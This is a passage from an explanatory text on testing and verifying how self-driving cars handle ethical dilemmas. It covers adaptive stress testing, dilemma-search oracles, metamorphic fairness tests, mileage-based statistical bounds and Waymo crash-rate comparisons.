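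Words cause a similar problem even when everyone accepts the rule. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the fact that no definition settles in advance every case a word might apply to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but whether it bans bicycles or roller skates is less clear. Stenseke notes that many legal systems deliberately leave laws vague so that courts can interpret them in new situations. A car that will hit somebody in less than a second can't wait for a court, so its software must already contain an interpretation.

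The rule against redirecting danger has this problem beside the float, because its baseline is braking in lane. Suppose the parade's marshals had closed one side of the street and sent traffic in both directions down the other, without moving the lane markings. The car's lane could then be the one painted on the road or the one the marshals had improvised. Which people have a claim not to be put in danger can depend on that choice, and the engineer can't determine from the rule which lane to use.

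Researchers in artificial intelligence have met a similar difficulty with plain facts. Turning the key starts a car only if the battery is charged, the tank isn't empty, there is no potato in the exhaust pipe, and so on. It is impossible to list every such condition, and John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called this the qualification problem. Moral rules have the problem in two ways, because an unlisted condition may change what an action will cause or whether it is right.

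### Whether a few principles are enough

Generalists reply that long lists of rules fail because the rules are too specific. The principle of minimising expected deaths, for example, gave an answer for the parade float without any rule about floats. A specification consisting of one abstract principle may never need another rule.

Applying abstract principles still takes a lot of information and judgement. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule in which an agent checks how each action would affect everybody's preferences. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, this takes 80 billion checks. A modern computer could do these quickly, but finding out what eight billion people prefer would be far harder. The simpler version, in which the agent consults only its own preferences, needs less information but gives absurd results, such as forbidding a judge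 who wouldn't want to go to prison from sending anyone there.

In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a short list of duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Each duty always counts, but another may outweigh it. His list can cover new cases, but he gave no formula for deciding which duty is stronger, which he thought takes judgement in each case. A verifier who adopted Ross's list would therefore still lack a specification for cases where duties conflict, which include most dilemmas.

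Minimising expected deaths avoids this problem because it has only one principle, but somebody must decide which deaths to count. Suppose the motorcyclist is a paramedic on his way to two more people, who are trapped under the float. If he dies, each of them faces an extra 0.10 risk of death. Swerving towards him (B) would then add 0.45 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.09 expected deaths, raising B's total from 0.45 to 0.54. Swerving into the wall (C), with 0.50, becomes the best option.

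Before the car could use this calculation, an engineer would have to make at least three judgements:

- **Which effects count.** The original figures included only people whom the car might hit. Counting people who would lose a rescuer raises the question of how far to follow the consequences, since the bystander on the pavement may be a doctor.
- **What the law permits.** It's unclear whether the EU ban on weighting people by personal characteristics covers a man's job when the car considers it only in order to estimate other people's risk.
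- **What the car may assume.** It might recognise the paramedic's uniform, but it can't know whether another ambulance is close behind. Then the extra risk to the trapped people might be almost zero, and B would be best again.

A generalist can fairly point out that the facts changed but the principle didn't. But a verifier checks the formula engineers wrote to represent the principle, and the formula for the float added up the risks to five people. A policy could provably minimise that sum and still swerve towards the paramedic. The engineers would correct the formula only after somebody thought of a case like this or came across one in testing.

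## Searching simulations for dilemmas nobody listed

Cases like the paramedic's are rare in real traffic, and people may die when one occurs. Testers can look for them in a simulator instead, where a program varies the traffic thousands of times and saves the runs that go wrong. This can find situations no engineer thought of, as long as the simulator can represent them and the tester has a way to recognise them.

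### Rewarding a program for causing failures

Random variation wastes most of its runs, because a good policy seldom fails. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe it as a Markov decision process, in which a program acts step by step and collects rewards. The program, known as the solver, controls the car's surroundings and not the car. At each step:

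1. The solver chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next movement or an error in the car's sensor readings.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the car responds.
3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.

Leaving out an optional hint during the run, the reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure has occurred} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s) & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ \log P(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

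Here $P(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance $a$, $\alpha$ is a large penalty, and $\beta f(s)$ is a further penalty for ending far from a failure. Because $\alpha$ is large, even an unlikely path to failure scores better than a path with no failure. Among paths that end in failure, the more likely one scores better. Suppose one path to failure needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The first scores 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 and the second ln 0.0001 = −9.2, so the solver ranks the first higher, which is ten times as likely.

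In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s (40 km/h) is 35 m from a crossing when a pedestrian starts to cross at 1 m/s. The solver controls the pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise. Here $f(s)$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian, so the solver quickly learns to bring them together. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

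Without the preference for likely paths, the solver could make the pedestrian sprint into the side of the car, which would reveal little about the policy. The probability of the most likely path to failure is also an upper limit on the probability of every other such path. This limit applies to each path separately, so a thousand slightly less likely paths could together make failure almost a thousand times as likely as the most likely path alone. The solver may also miss the most likely path, because the search can settle on one that is only more likely than similar paths.

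### Making the dilemma the failure

In *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping this search but counting ethical dilemmas as the failures. The tester first writes ethical rules, such as "don't harm humans". The solver then looks for a likely path to a dilemma, a state in which every available action breaks at least one of these rules.

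A collision is easy to detect, but recognising a dilemma requires trying the actions the car didn't take. If a run has 30 steps and the tester allows 50 manoeuvres at each, the simulator has to check 1,500 manoeuvres per run. The list of manoeuvres also has to be complete, since leaving out a safe one would create a false dilemma. The result depends just as much on the rules. Under rules as strict as those of ScenicRules, which count even a slight deviation from the centre of the lane as a violation, a badly parked van could create a dilemma.

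*Using AST to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes the aim as avoiding dilemmas instead of solving them. Engineers would study the path that led to a dilemma and change the car's earlier behaviour. According to the slides, the method doesn't yet consider the later effects of a decision. For example, driving at 50 km/h towards the overturned float may break no rule until the two people come into view, so the search would detect the dilemma only in the last 12 metres.

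A tester can work backwards from the need to be down to 37 km/h when the people come into view. If the car slows gently, at 2 m/s², it needs 22 m to slow from 50 to 37 km/h, so it must start braking about 34 m before the people. Engineers could add this requirement without first choosing between braking in lane (A), swerving towards the motorcyclist (B) and swerving into the wall (C).

Some dilemmas can't be prevented earlier in this way. Stanford HAI's *Designing ethical self driving cars* says that a car that always meets its duty of care could still be in a collision because of somebody else's violation, a mechanical failure, a falling tree or a sinkhole. It also points out that a car will do something in an unavoidable collision even if nobody designed that behaviour. Avoiding dilemmas therefore reduces how often the car has to choose, but a verifier still needs to know what it would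 do.

### A search path to the parade float

Suppose the simulation starts on an ordinary town street. A large vehicle is stopped at the roadside with two pedestrians behind it, a motorcyclist is approaching in the other lane, and a bystander is walking along the pavement. The only rule is that the car must not expose anyone to a serious risk of death. As before, we assume the car has time to swerve.

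The solver would probably first learn to send the two pedestrians into the road when the car is too close to stop. The car can still swerve into the empty lane, so this isn't yet a dilemma. The solver then makes the motorcyclist arrive earlier, which blocks that lane. Swerving into the wall would put the passenger at a risk of 0.25, so every option now breaks the rule and the search has succeeded.

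But the bystander is still not next to the wall, because moving him there would have made the path less likely without adding to the reward. Swerving into the wall therefore causes only 0.25 expected deaths, compared with 0.60 for braking and 0.45 for hitting the motorcyclist. The consequentialist and the contractualist would both choose the wall, so the search has found an easier dilemma than the parade float.

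To find the harder case, the tester could count a state as a failure only if the three standards each select a different action. This would steer the solver toward putting the bystander beside the wall, which raises the expected deaths there to 0.50 and makes the consequentialist standard select B. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, 2023) suggests a similar search for situations in which the available actions have nearly the same ethical status.

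Even this search would probably find a delivery van rather than a parade float. If pedestrians step out from behind a van once in a thousand encounters, and people lie beside an overturned float once in a million, the solver will return the van. The two scenarios could pose identical risks, but a network that recognises people walking may not recognise people lying down. The ethics may differ too, since the Japanese guidelines gave lower priority to somebody who had suddenly dashed into the road. To find the float, testers would have to exclude the van and search again, and the simulator would need a model of a float.

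### What current generators find

Most scenario generators look for collisions. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim's *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses one language model to write scenarios by setting the speeds of surrounding vehicles and their positions on a grid around the car. A more capable model gives it new instructions when the search stops improving. In the CARLA simulator, 90.79% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.09% for PAFOT, which uses a genetic algorithm, and 64.03% for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback. However, PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour. These percentages don't measure how often the collisions would happen in traffic.

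Ghazal and colleagues classed about 60% of their method's collisions as avoidable, with averages of 40% and 80% under two different policies for the car's speed. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The required distance in metres is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

By this definition, the collision beside the float could count as avoidable, because two seconds before impact the car is about 27 m from the two people and needs only 16.4 m to stop. But its sensors can't detect them yet, and the formula has no term for visibility or reaction time. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if the car's sensors perceive the object for long enough before impact, which would make this one unavoidable.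 That classification is right about the last 12 metres but doesn't account for the car's approach speed. Ghazal and colleagues describe their own measure as weak evidence that a collision exposes a fault someone could correct.

They treat avoidable collisions as the useful ones, which makes sense when looking for faults. Anyone looking for dilemmas should keep the unavoidable ones instead, because a car that could have avoided a collision could have obeyed every rule against collisions.

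Other generators start from recordings of ordinary driving. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) turns them into collisions with a chosen type and time before impact. *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (Dyro, Foutter and colleagues, 2024) alters another vehicle's predicted path until it hits the car, while keeping its behaviour close to what a model learned from real data. It then groups similar collisions so that testers can review a few representative ones. Staying close to real data makes the scenarios more believable, but may also exclude the strange behaviour that leads to an unforeseen dilemma.

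### Unfamiliar scenes without a dilemma

Long-tail benchmarks test policies on rare situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), whose paired scenes Guan and colleagues cited as evidence of shortcuts, has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one also contains something unfamiliar, from 17 new types of scenario. Across seven learned policies, success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. TransFuser++, for example, successfully completed 78.5% of the familiar routes but 61.1% of the unfamiliar ones.

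When a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way, the four best policies' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. One of them, SimLingo, hit pedestrians walking along its lane in 87% of runs. On roads blocked by lorries, vans or hay bales, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, although the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so better cameras would not have helped. A conventional program with the same kind of access to the simulator's data completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so the routes were passable.

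In the result most relevant to the float, two policies were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, human-like legs than to low ones such as pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. People lying on the road are also low, so this suggests, though only indirectly, that a policy might drive into the two people without making anything like a choice between them and the motorcyclist. A tester should therefore first check that the policy reacts to them when the other lane is empty.

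*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects rare situations from real driving by Waymo's vehicles. Software searched the recordings for 11 categories, such as construction, cut-ins and unusual objects, and people reviewed the results. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, the software selected about 0.1% of the driving and the reviewers kept about 0.03%. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments. The recordings are more realistic than CARLA, but they can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

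### What a simulator cannot generate

The solver can only combine things that the simulator contains. If simulated pedestrians can only stand or walk, the solver will never find one lying down, whatever reward it is given. Generative simulators loosen this limit. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model generates camera and lidar (laser distance measurement) data for events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

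A simulated elephant can look real without moving like a real one. Guan and colleagues warn that a world model's output may look plausible while missing rare interactions or the effects of the car's own actions, and they recommend validating the images and the behaviour separately. Validation is hardest for unforeseen situations, because there are few or no recordings to compare with.

Simulator errors can hide a dilemma as well as create one. Suppose the simulator assumes braking at 8 m/s², but on the damp road the car brakes at only 6 m/s². A car that approaches the float at 37 km/h stops in time in the simulator, but on the real street it hits the two people at about 17 km/h. A solver may also find a mistake in the simulated physics and exploit it repeatedly to create false dilemmas, because the reward is the same whether the fault is in the car or in the simulator. Wrong probabilities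 change which failure the solver reports as most likely.

Gerstenecker and colleagues regard good performance in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. They also accept that testing can never fully solve the problem of rare situations, since there are always more scenarios that nobody has generated.

### A dilemma arrives without a correct answer

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide which output is correct for a given test case. For a blocked road, the oracle can be "stop before the obstacle". A dilemma search only shows that every action breaks a rule, so the tester has no basis for marking the car's choice as a pass or a fail.

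Akintunde and colleagues propose a separate template for each ethical theory. The deontological oracle gives each action a value and checks whether the car's action comes close enough to the best one. The consequentialist oracle assigns a value to the effects of a sequence of actions on everyone affected. For virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it expresses, the oracle compares the car's behaviour with that of an ideal driver, or "robotic saint".

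Their deontological example gives blocking an ambulance a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. A car that blocks the ambulance fails if it does so to avoid scratching another car, but passes if it does so to avoid seriously injuring a pedestrian. "Close enough" also needs a numerical definition. In the float example, a consequentialist oracle with a tolerance of 0.06 expected deaths would pass both B and C, while one with a tolerance of 0.04 would pass only B.

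The proposed system would show some of its verdicts to stakeholders and adjust the oracle when they disagree. The process ends when the stakeholders accept the verdicts, even if the car is still failing. Different groups may end up with different oracles, which they can use to discuss their disagreement, though Akintunde and colleagues don't claim to resolve it.

Xu and colleagues used human judgement more directly. Experts scored three possible trajectories in each scene from 0 to 10, and a policy scores well if its plan resembles one they rated highly. The experts had to score at least one trajectory above 6. That is reasonable for ordinary rare events, but in a dilemma it would force them to approve of something, and the score wouldn't show which ethical theory they had applied.

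### Checking relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing partly avoids the need for an oracle. The tester changes a scene in a known way and checks how the output changes, without having to know which output was correct. One such test compares a young pedestrian with an old one to check for the weighting that German and EU law forbid. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in a fairness relation that also covers features such as gender and skin tone. A tester could also change the skin colour of the two people beside the float, or swap a red coat for an equally visible blue one. If the car brakes in one version and swerves in the other, something is wrong whether or not braking was right.

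Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, applied this idea to language models. They wrote 3,157 descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added a personal characteristic to each, and asked four models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, 61% when it described them as female, and 10% when it described them as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label. GPT-4o stopped almost every time, with only small differences.

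These were general-purpose models answering a question, and three of them were small, so the figures don't show how a current driving policy behaves. Qwen-3 may also have inferred that a paralysed person would not step into the road. The test can't distinguish that mistake from prejudice, but the pedestrian would be in danger either way.

Images are harder to change one feature at a time, so for models that take images, Yoldas and colleagues compared each model's stopping decisions with its own predictions about the pedestrian. If a model stops less often for people it classifies as older, the cause could be their age or something else in those pictures. Swapping the figures in a simulated scene avoids this ambiguity.

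Tang and colleagues' other three relations require the car to spare humans before animals, keep casualties to the smaller of two groups, and favour pedestrians who obey traffic rules. These assume part of the answer to the dilemmas they test. With two people in one lane and a motorcyclist in the other, the casualty relation would require B, so a car that follows the prohibition on redirecting danger would fail it.

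They tried the method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator, at speeds such as 100 km/h. In one scene the car hit a pedestrian instead of a boar, and in another it tended to spare a woman ahead and hit a girl in the left lane. The car may have preferred the left lane, so the second result is evidence of age bias only if the car still spares the woman when the two swap places.

A more neutral relation concerns risk. If scene $s'$ is the same as scene $s$ except that action $a$ is more dangerous for somebody, the car should not become more likely to choose it:

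$$\Pr(a \mid s') \le \Pr(a \mid s)$$

Counting deaths, limiting the highest risk and refusing to redirect danger all satisfy this relation. The cost function by Geisslinger and colleagues can violate it. Suppose an action puts four people at a risk of 0.30 each and a fifth at no risk. Raising the fifth person's risk to 0.10 increases the average risk by 0.02 but reduces the average difference between people by 0.04. With equal weights, the total cost falls by 0.02, so the planner ranks the action higher because it endangers one more person. An egalitarian might defend this ranking, but a manufacturer should at least know about it before release.

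Carelessly chosen relations can penalise correct driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when more road users appear. But if one of them is a motorcyclist in the lane the car was about to enter, the car may have good reason to steer differently. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract relations from traffic rules, and three experts judged whether the relations matched the rules. Such a check is necessary, but it can't establish how a car should act where the traffic rules give no answer.

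The fairness and risk relations together still don't determine what the car should do, since a car that always brakes in its lane and one that always swerves left each satisfy both relations.

### Testing common sense instead

Some critics would drop dilemmas from testing. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that they are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* instead proposes changing their premises to make them more practical, and testing a car's common sense on the road as part of testing the rules of the road. We presume that people who pass a driving test have enough common sense to behave ethically in new situations, but we have no reason to presume this of a car.

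*Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, published by Inside Autonomous Vehicles, describes a proposal for driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. On the street with the float, a tester could check whether the car slows before the wreck, and whether it also slows for a fallen tree or a skip that blocks the view just as much. This test covers situations that cars meet far more often than the last 12 metres, and a failure gives engineers something to correct.

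Parts of the test still need an oracle. Testers can use the stopping-distance formula to define a safe speed, and a metamorphic relation to check that the car treats similar scenes uniformly. No such formula defines "reasonable", so somebody has to judge whether it is reasonable to wait two minutes behind a stopped van or to cross a solid line to pass it.

A car that passes the tests should seldom be going too fast to stop when it comes upon people hidden behind a wreck. But the testers still won't know which way it will turn if a tree falls across its lane and every way out endangers somebody.

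## What road mileage can and cannot show

A simulator can produce a dilemma on demand, but testers still need to know how the car behaves on real streets. Manufacturers often cite their cars' mileage and crash records as evidence. These records are strong evidence about common events but very weak evidence about events as rare as the parade float.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability $p$ on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

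$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For example, after 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. The true rate could be higher, but then a run with no failures would have been unlikely.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about their work, gives the figure they started from, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of American driving. Treating each mile as a trial, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least this safe is

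$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

When Kalra and Paddock did their analysis, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than twelve years to drive far enough to demonstrate their safety, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show a car to be safe before its release.

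Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 2016 figure, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths, whoever was at fault. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

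### Two dilemmas in 220 million miles

Nobody has measured how often cars meet ethical dilemmas. Suppose they meet one per 100 million miles, which is about the rate of road deaths. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) analysed just over 220 million miles driven up to the end of March. At that rate, a fleet with that mileage should have met about two dilemmas, and there is an 11% chance that it met none.

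Suppose a policy met two dilemmas and resolved both correctly. The approximation $3/n$ is useless for such a small number, but the exact formula gives $1 - \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.78$, so at 95% confidence the policy could still be wrong in as many as 78% of dilemmas. A policy that chose correctly half the time would get both right in one case out of four.

| Dilemmas met, all resolved correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Miles needed |
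|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 200 million |
| 10 | 26% | 1 billion |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 billion |
| 299 | 1% | 29.9 billion |

One mistake would raise the last requirement from 299 dilemmas to about 470. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace 30 billion miles would take 150 years. If every car in the United States ran the same policy, they would cover that distance in less than four days, since Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. But the manufacturer would have to release the policy to everyone before collecting the evidence that it was fit for release.

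These distances scale with the stipulated rate. If dilemmas were ten times as common, 3 billion miles would be enough.

Someone also has to find the dilemmas and judge the car's choices. Crash reports are a poor way to find dilemmas. Suppose the car beside the float swerves towards the motorcyclist, who brakes hard and escapes unhurt. The car has exposed him to a 0.45 risk of death, but there is no crash to report. Reviewers could search the sensor recordings instead, but they would still need a test oracle to mark the swerve as right or wrong.

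### When the trials are not identical

The formula assumes that the same system faces the same kind of trial every time. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends Kalra and Paddock's inference but says it requires both the system and the way people use it to stay unchanged.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases, as researchers commonly do when they study safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling makes sense for estimating the fleet's overall effect on crashes. It is much harder to justify for assessing how the current release handles dilemmas, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations that the engineers weren't trying to affect. If Waymo counted only the miles driven since the last release, and each release lasted three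 months, it would have about 50 million miles per release. At the assumed rate of dilemmas, there is a 60% chance that the fleet wouldn't encounter one before the next release.

Updates plausibly do usually improve a policy in common situations, since engineers would notice if the car became worse at junctions. Miles driven before an update may therefore understate the policy's safety in those situations. But an update could also make the car worse in a rare situation, such as beside an overturned float, without anyone noticing.

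Roads also change. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company had driven few miles on freeways, so its excellent results provided no evidence about freeway construction zones. The comparison also includes no cities with much snow.

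Roadworks also break the assumption that trials are independent. If one confusing layout stays in place for a month, hundreds of cars running the same software may drive through it. They will probably react in much the same way, so a hundred successes there provide little more evidence than one.

Even 299 correctly resolved dilemmas would support only a claim about the policy's average performance on the kinds of dilemma the fleet happened to meet. If one dilemma in 200 involves people lying on the road, and the policy gets all of those wrong and every other kind right, it would still have a 22% chance of resolving 299 in a row correctly, because it might not meet any of that kind.

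### Estimating what the fleet has not yet met

A fleet's records can give some idea of how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does this using the number of situation types recorded exactly once.

Suppose each type $i$ has probability $p_i$, and the fleet has recorded $N$ situations. The fleet has missed type $i$ every time with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so the expected total probability of all the unseen types is

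$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^N$$

The chance of having met type $i$ exactly once is $N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. If $N_1$ is the number of types met exactly once, its expected value divided by $N$ is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[N_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums are almost identical when $N$ is large, so $N_1/N$ estimates the chance that the next situation will be of a new type. If a fleet has recorded 20,000 emergency manoeuvres, and 300 types appear only once, about 1.5% of future emergencies should be of a new type. The method is attractive for unforeseen situations because it needs no list of the unseen types.

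But the answer depends on how engineers classify the records. If they classify the float as a "large object blocking the view", the fleet has met thousands of examples and the estimate will be close to zero. If they also include the two people and the motorcyclist, almost every situation is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. A useful classification would group two scenes only if the policy is bound to treat them alike, and nobody can tell that from the outside.

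With very few records, the estimate is worthless. If a fleet has met two dilemmas of different types, $N_1/N = 2/2$, which would mean that every future dilemma will be of a new type. If both were of the same type, the estimate is zero. The estimate also depends on the fleet's software recording each situation correctly. A car that mistakes two people on the road for debris will record the encounter as debris.

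Finally, the emergencies not yet seen may account for much of the danger even if their combined probability is small. In 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The driverless car dragged her and probably injured her further. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this as one of two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. Even if Cruise's engineers had estimated that 1.5% of emergencies were still unseen, they would not have known from that figure to prepare for this one.

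### What the crash records show

Road data are far better evidence about ordinary crashes, which happen often enough to be counted. The main difficulty is making a fair comparison with human drivers, because companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the NHTSA reports and compares them with human drivers' crashes in police records from the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

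Researchers at Waymo used the same approach in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They found significantly lower rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than the human benchmarks, and no crash type with a significantly higher rate.

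Teoh and colleagues work independently of the company, two of them at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They handled the reporting problem differently. They read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Of those that did, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

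| Study | Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | Crashes between vehicles at junctions in which an airbag opened | 91% | 76–98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | All crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury crashes | 81% | 68–89% |
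| Waymo, to June 2026 | Injury crashes | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

We calculated the intervals in the last two rows from Waymo's published totals and treated the human rate as exact, so the intervals are slightly too narrow. Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

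Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites reductions of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in injury claims. Even compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Injuries fell partly because nearly half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. But an airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which one opened also fell, by 82%.

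The three methods give such similar results that it is hard to doubt this fleet causes much less harm per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, draws this conclusion in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), though only "on a limited scale". The result doesn't extend to other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about their mileage. Teoh and colleagues warn that being safer than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

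The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same places had about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

### Who bears the remaining risk

A fleet can cause fewer injuries in total while exposing some people to more danger than before. Waymo's breakdown by type of crash provides some evidence that this has not happened:

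| Injury crashes | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample, the crash rate for cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. This estimate was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been much lower or much higher than the human rate. Waymo's more recent figures make a higher rate look unlikely.

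However, the mix of crashes has changed. Rear-end collisions would make up about 17% of injury crashes at human rates, but they account for 48% of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies this mix for every company that reports to NHTSA, since comparing shares doesn't require mileage. Shares can't show whether a type of crash has become more frequent, because its share also grows when other types become rarer. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate. Other vehicles ran into them at 0.60 times the human rate, though the interval (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no improvement.

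None of these counts distinguishes between the car's choices beside the parade float. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury anyone suffered, because the NHTSA reports don't record how many people were hurt. Whether the car braked in its lane and killed both people or swerved and killed the motorcyclist, the result would count as one crash with a serious injury or death. If the car forced him into a wall without touching him, the comparison would leave him out, since it includes only crashes in which something hit the Waymo car. This exclusion is fair for comparing totals, because police records treat human drivers the same way, but it omits a person to whom the car redirected danger without contact.

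Crash data show even less about whether a car meets its duties. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, which it regards as a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. This is useful evidence about how the car drives, but a car can also breach a duty without crashing. For example, it could pass a thousand wrecks at 50 km/h and hit nobody only because nobody happened to be behind them. A car that does hit somebody may still have done everything it should have. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a Waymo car that had hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The crash rate for the whole fleet can't show whether that car was approaching slowly enough for that street.

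### The consequentialist's reply

A consequentialist can accept all this and deny that it matters much. Suppose that every dilemma is like the parade float and that the policy always picks the worst option, with 0.60 expected deaths instead of 0.45. At one dilemma per 100 million miles, this adds 0.15 deaths over that distance, while human drivers cause 1.09. A fleet that reduced all other deaths by 14% would offset the deaths from getting every dilemma wrong. Keeping such a fleet off the road until someone has verified its choices would lead to more deaths than the wrong choices do. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) similarly argued that accepting imperfect cars early may help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, though it warned that a bad crash could provoke a public backlash and stop the industry.

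The consequentialist can add that nobody verifies how human drivers would choose in a dilemma before licensing them. Most duties exist because breaking them tends to hurt people. A fleet that keeps driving too fast where its view is blocked, for example, will eventually hit somebody, and the crash will appear in the data.

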